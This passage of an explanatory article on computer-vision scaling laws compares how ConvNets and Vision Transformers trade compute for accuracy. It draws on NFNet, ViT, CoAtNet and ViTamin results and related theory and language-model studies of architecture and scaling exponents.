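The compute figures are approximate too. Smith and colleagues estimated NFNet compute "by eye" from each model's typical training speed. For the ViTs, they used TPU v4 training speeds from Lucas Beyer, an author of all three ViT papers, which makes a bias against ViTs less likely. They also acknowledged optimizing the NFNets for TPU v4, the only one of the two chips on which NFNet-F7+ uses less compute than ViT-g/14.

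### What a tie near the error floor can exclude

The scaling law that Zhai and colleagues fitted to fine-tuned ViTs gives an estimate of how large an efficiency gap this tie could hide. At ViT-g/14's budget of 8,750 TPU v3 core-days, the error that more compute could remove is only 1.1 points. Halving the compute multiplies that error by 2^0.35, or 1.27, which lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points.

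The same calculation gives the deficit a less efficient ConvNet would show at equal compute if it had the ViTs' exponent and floor. Neither paper reports these figures. The last column repeats the calculation for 35 core-days, roughly the smallest budget Smith and colleagues used.

| Compute the ConvNet needs to match a ViT | Deficit at 8,750 core-days | Deficit at 35 core-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 0.07 points | 0.5 points |
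| 1.5 times | 0.17 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 times | 0.30 points | 2.1 points |
| 4 times | 0.68 points | 4.7 points |
| 10 times | 1.34 points | 9.3 points |

The differences in fine-tuning and the sampling error could together hide a few tenths of a point. The match is therefore strong evidence against a tenfold disadvantage for NFNets and fairly good evidence against a fourfold one. It can't exclude a modest advantage for NFNets or a twofold disadvantage, which is the lower end of the saving Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported.

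The calculation depends on the estimated error floor, which is specific to these ViTs and their training recipe rather than a property of ImageNet. *Getting ViT in Shape* lists CoCa, a model trained on both labelled and captioned images, at 91.0% accuracy. That is a 9.0% error rate, level with the estimated floor. If the true floor is lower, more of the error is removable, and a given efficiency gap could produce a larger accuracy deficit. The fit also predicts 89.9% accuracy for ViT-g/14, which scored 90.2%. This 0.3-point difference is about as large as the effect of halving the compute.

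Scores after fine-tuning can fail to reflect differences in pre-training, even without a floor on ImageNet. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) collected more than 4,800 experiments with ViTs, Mixers and ResNets, and compared accuracy on the pre-training dataset with accuracy on more than 20 other tasks, mostly using a few labelled examples per class. As pre-training accuracy rose, accuracy on most of the other tasks levelled off well below 100%. Models with similar pre-training accuracy could also rank differently from one task to another. Smith and colleagues saw a milder mismatch, in that the NFNets with the lowest loss on JFT were not always the best after fine-tuning. They tested only ImageNet, so their result doesn't show whether NFNets also match ViTs on other tasks.

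### Missing slopes

All three ViTs in the comparison used more TPU v4 compute than the largest NFNet run, so the smaller NFNets can't be compared with ViTs trained on similar budgets. The two families could have different exponents and still perform equally near the top of the range. If the exponents were 0.35 for ViTs and 0.30 for NFNets, with equal floors, a tie at 110,000 core-hours would mean that an NFNet needed only about 40% as much compute to match a ViT trained for 400 core-hours, but fell behind at larger budgets. Testing both families at small budgets would have used less compute and, as the table shows, been much more sensitive.

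The earlier NFNet-F4+ scored 89.2% with 1,860 core-days of compute, against 89.1% predicted by the ViT fit, despite training on a tenth as many distinct images. NFNet-F7+ scored 90.3% against a predicted 90.0%. These two results are not enough to tell whether ConvNets and ViTs improve at different rates with compute, because the budgets differ by a factor of only 5.6. Over that range, scaling exponents of 0.35 for one architecture and 0.30 for the other would change the compute multiplier by a factor of 1.3, which is too little to detect with two models trained on different data.

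Comparing ConvNets and ViTs by their held-out loss on JFT would avoid the ImageNet floor. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) fitted a law to the loss of ViTs on the same dataset, JFT-4B, a month before Smith and colleagues published. But that study was about networks with many weights set to zero, and Smith and colleagues gave no coefficients for their own trend. Their straight line for NFNets shows that ConvNets keep improving with compute, but it doesn't show whether they improve as fast as ViTs.

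### Hybrids and the reply open to the researchers

Smith and colleagues left out the results for CoAtNet, which uses convolution in its early stages and attention in its later ones. These results are the strongest published evidence that architecture still affected the compute needed at this scale. Dai and colleagues reported that CoAtNet-4 reached 89.11% with 950 TPU v3 core-days, about half as many as NFNet-F4+ used to reach 89.2% on the same dataset. CoAtNet-6 reached 90.45% with 6,600 core-days, or about 158,000 core-hours, against roughly 250,000 core-hours for NFNet-F7+. The training recipes also differed, so these results suggest that the NFNets needed about 1.6 to 2 times as much compute, but they don't prove that architecture was the cause.

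Dai and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, training five networks of similar size and computational cost for three epochs on JFT, with attention replacing convolution in progressively more stages. The two networks with the most even mixtures of convolution and attention fitted the data best, followed by a ViT-like network, and the fully convolutional one came last. When trained on ImageNet alone, the convolutional network had one of the smallest gaps between training and test performance, and the ViT-like one had by far the largest. These results support the older view that attention benefits more from large datasets, but the test covered only one model size and did not use NFNet's convolutional blocks.

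Smith and colleagues could reply that they claimed only that there is "no strong evidence" that pre-trained ViTs outperform pre-trained ConvNets in a fair evaluation, not that they had proved the two families equal. It would then be up to those who believe ViTs are superior to compare them with a well-tuned modern ConvNet. The error floor could hide a twofold gap, but that isn't evidence that the gap exists. This is a good reply to the claim that ConvNets can't compete at scale. It doesn't support the stronger claim that compute and data matter most, because the experiments varied compute within one family and never varied the architecture while holding the data and recipe fixed.

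## 2017 to 2026: measured exponents and results beyond ImageNet

### The view that architecture only shifts the curve

Smith and colleagues left open whether ConvNets and ViTs improve at the same rate, but research from before the ViT existed gave reason to expect similar rates. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as the training set grows in several applications. They found that error followed a power law in each one, with an exponent that depended on the application. Better architectures and optimizers improved the constant factor but not the exponent.

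These are data exponents, which describe how error falls as the number of training examples grows. A compute exponent also reflects the benefit of larger models, so the two can differ.

One theory ties the data exponent to the data's intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent ways examples vary. For photographs, d is far smaller than the number of pixels. Suppose a network's error on a new image is proportional to the distance to the nearest training image. In d dimensions, halving that distance takes 2^d times as many images, so error falls as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training images. If d is 4, the exponent is 0.25 and halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

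Architecture doesn't appear in this formula. However, *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) explains that the argument assumes a model of effectively unlimited size and shows only that the exponent is of order 1/d. An architecture could therefore change the exponent from 0.30 to 0.35 without contradicting the theory. *Getting ViT in Shape* found that the data exponent was the same whether the researchers varied a ViT's depth, width or MLP size. This agrees with the theory but covers only changes within one architecture family.

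### Exponents for ResNets, ViTs and Mixers

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also fitted data exponents for two ResNets, two ViTs and two Mixers, which they pre-trained on subsets of the 300-million-image JFT and tested for few-shot accuracy. Within each family, the larger model had the steeper curve, so a fair comparison between families needs models of similar size. This study did not have them, as its larger ResNet had 494 million weights and its larger ViT had 110 million.

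The study also shows how uncertain a fitted exponent can be. For ViT-B/16, five curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40, each with its own constant factor and error floor, fitted the measurements almost equally well, because a steep curve with a high floor can look much like a shallow curve with a low one. The exponent 0.24 fitted best up to 500 million training images, but 0.40 better predicted the error at 1 to 2 billion. Ten times as much data would divide the error above the floor by 1.7 with the first exponent and by 2.5 with the second.

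The researchers recommend choosing a scaling law by how well it predicts results it was not fitted to. They also propose a more flexible formula, which in the notation used for the earlier laws is

(E − c) / (E₀ − E)^α = a·x^(−b)

where x is the number of images seen and E₀ is the error of random guessing. Setting α to zero gives the ordinary law, while a positive α lets the formula follow the early part of training, before error settles into a power law. It gave the best predictions in more than 70% of 72 image tasks, and it produced larger exponents than the older formulas did. The same training runs can thus yield different exponents, depending on the formula.

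### When built-in assumptions change the exponent

A more detailed theory predicts that ConvNets can have the better exponent. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) studies artificial sentences generated by a random grammar. A hidden symbol expands into a few others, these expand in turn, and the symbols present after several rounds form the sentence. Every symbol has m equally likely expansions. The network has to predict the last symbol of the sentence from the rest.

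To predict well, the network must infer the hidden symbols from correlations between the last symbol and groups of earlier ones. These correlations weaken with distance in the tree, so a Transformer needs m² times as much data to learn each further level. A ConvNet uses the same filters at every position, just as the grammar uses the same rules, so once it can decode one group of symbols, it can decode every group. It can then relate the last symbol directly to hidden symbols, which are closer to it in the tree, so each further level takes only m times as much data.

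Learning a level reduces the excess loss by the same factor in both networks, so the ConvNet's data exponent is twice the Transformer's. In one experiment, with 16 possible symbols, pairwise expansions and m = 4, the measured losses followed the predicted exponents of 1 and 0.5. Switching the Transformer from Adam to SGD moved its curve sideways without changing the slope. The researchers also trained networks with local filters that differed from position to position. These networks initially kept up with the ConvNet but later improved at the Transformer's slower rate, which suggests the ConvNet's advantage came mainly from sharing weights rather than locality.

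This is good evidence that an inductive bias can change an exponent, but the experiment was very favorable to ConvNets. The filters matched the branches of the grammar exactly, and the simplified Transformer had no MLPs. Photographs fit a ConvNet's assumptions less well because the sky, for example, usually appears at the top.

Built-in assumptions can also matter for physical data. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compared networks that predict the forces on atoms and found that the compute exponent differed with the level of symmetry built into the architecture. One such symmetry is that rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms. A ConvNet's translation equivariance is a similar assumption, but this result doesn't show how much it helps with images.

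### Evidence from language models

The claim that architecture changes only the constant can also be tested on language models. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models with ten kinds of architecture on the same text, and found that the best architecture changed with scale. With about 16 million weights each, a standard Transformer and a network using lightweight convolutions had nearly equal losses, at 2.47 and 2.50. With 2 to 3 billion weights, the Transformer's loss was 1.49 and the convolutional network's was 1.75.

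Convolution clearly scaled worse in this study, but all models trained for the same number of steps, so the results don't show each architecture's best performance at a given compute budget. Convolution may also suit text less well than images. Tay and colleagues note that many of their fine-tuning tasks require relating separate passages, which convolutional networks are poorly equipped to do.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. They subtracted an estimated floor from the loss and compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same remaining loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a remaining loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, a widening gap that is expected if the exponents differ. A Transformer with several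 post-2017 improvements had almost the same exponent as one without them. All the models had fewer than 30 million weights, and the researchers acknowledge that better tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the gap.

In a 2026 study, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues tuned a separate training recipe for each architecture. They tested a boundary operator, which rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of an early group. A standard Transformer needed 1.12 times as much compute as this version at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 1.25 times as much at 10²⁰. Also growing the model, by copying some of its layers partway through training, raised these ratios to 1.30 and 1.55. A run with eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit landed close to the predicted curve.

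A rise from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold range of compute implies an exponent only about 4% larger. Detecting this difference took careful tuning. When the researchers trained the version with the boundary operator using the standard Transformer's recipe, its exponent no longer improved. Comparing ConvNets and ViTs with the same recipe could therefore hide a real difference in exponents or create a false one.

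These studies show that the rule reported by Hestness and colleagues has exceptions. They don't show which image architecture has the better exponent, because they tested LSTMs on text rather than ConvNets on images. No published image study appears to have fitted compute exponents to both ConvNets and ViTs under one protocol.

### ConvNeXt and ViT under one training scheme

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) come closest to such a comparison in *ViTamin*. They trained ViTs and ConvNeXts, the modernized ConvNets described earlier, with CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together so that matching images and captions get similar vectors. The model can then perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying an image without any labelled examples, by comparing the image's vector with those of the class names. They trained on DataComp-1B, a public set of about 1.28 billion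 captioned images.

The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, with the ViT first and the ConvNeXt second. The ViTs use 16-pixel patches.

| Model size (weights in the image network) | 128 million images seen | 512 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (22 and 29 million) | 38.4% and 37.0% | 53.8% and 53.3% | 59.8% and 59.9% |
| Base (86 and 88 million) | 45.8% and 41.4% | 60.0% and 59.4% | 65.6% and 65.3% |
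| Large (304 and 350 million) | 49.4% and 42.8% | 66.4% and 63.0% | 71.9% and 70.2% |

The researchers concluded that ViTs scale best with model size, and the table supports this: with 1.28 billion images, going from base to large added 6.3 points for the ViT and 4.9 for the ConvNeXt. But the ViT's lead shrinks at every model size as the data increases, from 6.6 to 1.7 points for the large models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pure ConvNets had limited capacity when data is abundant, as the researchers suggested.

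More compute allows both bigger models and more data, so these two trends partly cancel. The ViT's lead is 1.4 points for the small models trained on the least data, 0.6 points for the base models trained on 512 million images, and 1.7 points for the large models trained on the most data. Compute rises about 110-fold from the first of these settings to the last.

The study doesn't report compute multipliers, but its accuracies and operation counts allow an estimate, using the same kind of interpolation as for the 2020 ViT study. At the smallest budget, ConvNeXt needs about 1.2 times as much compute as a ViT for equal accuracy. The ratio falls to about 1.0 as the ViT's compute grows 34-fold, then jumps to about 1.8 for the largest ConvNeXt. The jump is weak evidence of a difference in exponents because it depends on that one model, whose training schedule may not have suited it.

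Accuracy here is far from its ceiling, so this test is much more sensitive than the 2023 comparison on fine-tuned ImageNet, which was nearly a tie. Going from the small to the base ViT took 3.4 times the compute and added 5.8 points, so a ConvNet half as compute-efficient as a ViT should score about 3 points lower. At base size with 1.28 billion images, ConvNeXt trailed by only 0.3 points. This is strong evidence that modern ConvNets can be about as efficient as ViTs at moderate scale. But NFNet-F7+ saw about 25 times as many images in pre-training, and the results for the largest models here don't settle whether ConvNets keep up at such budgets.

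Hybrids did better than pure ConvNets or pure ViTs. The base-size CoAtNet reached 68.5% with 1.28 billion images and about as many operations as the other two base models. By the same calculation, a ViT would need about 1.8 times as much compute to match it. Architecture therefore still affected how much compute was needed in this study, even where pure ConvNets and ViTs were nearly equal.

### Results beyond ImageNet accuracy

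The same models ranked differently on other tests. The table gives scores after 1.28 billion images, again with the ViT listed first. The shifted versions of ImageNet include sketches and unusual images of familiar classes. VTAB is a varied collection of image tasks, and retrieval means matching images with captions.

| Test | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted versions of ImageNet | 47.2 and 47.8 | 53.1 and 54.0 | 59.9 and 59.1 |
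| VTAB | 51.3 and 52.7 | 55.3 and 54.2 | 59.9 and 57.0 |
| Retrieval | 47.5 and 48.3 | 51.7 and 51.7 | 56.0 and 55.5 |
| Average of 38 datasets | 50.9 and 51.3 | 55.6 and 54.7 | 60.1 and 58.3 |

ConvNeXt leads on all four measures at the small size, and the ViT leads on all four at the large size. At base size, ConvNeXt is slightly behind on ImageNet itself but ahead on the shifted images.

Chen, Yu and colleagues suggest that the ViT's advantage comes partly from the finer detail in its final output. ConvNeXt ends with a 7 by 7 grid, while a ViT with 16-pixel patches keeps its 14 by 14 grid. Captions describe more of a scene than a single class label does, so the finer grid may help more with captions. ConvNeXt beat ViTs with 32-pixel patches, which also have a 7 by 7 grid, but those ViTs use about a quarter as many operations, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the grid from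 that of compute.

Models with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared ConvNeXts and ViTs trained either on class labels or with CLIP. ConvNeXt was usually better calibrated, meaning its confidence was closer to how often it was right. It also did better in six of seven comparisons on PUG-ImageNet, a set of computer-generated images. Among the models trained on labels, ConvNeXt was more robust, while the ViT relied more on an object's shape than on its texture.

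*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) compared ViTs with ConvNets on the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. It treated the puzzles as a problem of turning one image into another, and tested three sizes of ViT and three of U-Net, a ConvNet that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again. The ViTs were consistently more accurate, though the U-Nets also did reasonably well. Data was limited enough for a ViT with 66 million weights to overfit, so ViTs don't always need very large datasets to beat ConvNets.

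### Practical reasons for choosing an architecture

Developers may choose a ViT because it makes some training shortcuts easier, such as masking, which trains the network on only some of the patches in each image. A ViT can drop the hidden patches from its sequence and skip their computation. A ConvNet is designed to process a complete grid, and according to *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023), masking speeds up ConvNeXt only modestly because efficient support for convolution on incomplete grids is lacking.

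ConvNets can save compute by training on smaller images instead. In the same study, training images could be shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels for ConvNeXt-T and 96 by 96 for the larger ConvNeXt-B while losing no more than 1.5 points of accuracy. A 96 by 96 image has less than a fifth as many pixels as a 224 by 224 one, and the compute needed for convolution falls in proportion. This removes much of the ViT's practical advantage in CLIP training, though not for methods that require masking.

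Memory can matter as much as the number of operations. Chen, Yu and colleagues could fit batches of only about 8,000 images on 64 GPUs when training the largest CoAtNet, while the other large models used batches of about 16,000 on 32 GPUs. With 1.28 billion training images, CoAtNet gained only 2.8 points from its base to its large version, and the researchers say its memory use limited how well it scaled.

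Their own hybrid, ViTamin, reduces this problem by using only six convolutional blocks while the feature maps are large. It switches to attention once the grid has shrunk to 14 by 14, which also avoids the quadratic compute of attention at high resolution. ViTamin-L reached 73.9% in the same test, two percentage points more than the large ViT.

ViTs also benefit from being the standard choice. Models that combine images and text usually already use a Transformer for text, and most CLIP research has used ViTs for images. Chen, Yu and colleagues describe the belief that ViTs scale much better as common "yet unverified". As long as developers act on that belief, ViTs will receive most of the tuning and the largest training runs, and there will be few large ConvNets to compare them with.
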